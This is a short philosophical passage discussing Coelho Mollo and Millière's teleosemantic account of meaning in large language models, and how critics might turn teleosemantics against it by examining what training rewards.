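The frog's inner state can be about food without the frog being very intelligent. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand language or have mental properties. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what their result achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. If their argument succeeds, it at least answers the complaint that a model's words are about nothing, but it does not show that the model can reason well with them.

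Critics can also use teleosemantics. They can accept that optimisation gives states their meaning but argue that training on text or ratings gives a model the wrong functions. To support this, they would have to examine what the training rewarded and what the model's states do, and they could no longer object merely that the model was trained on an objective function.
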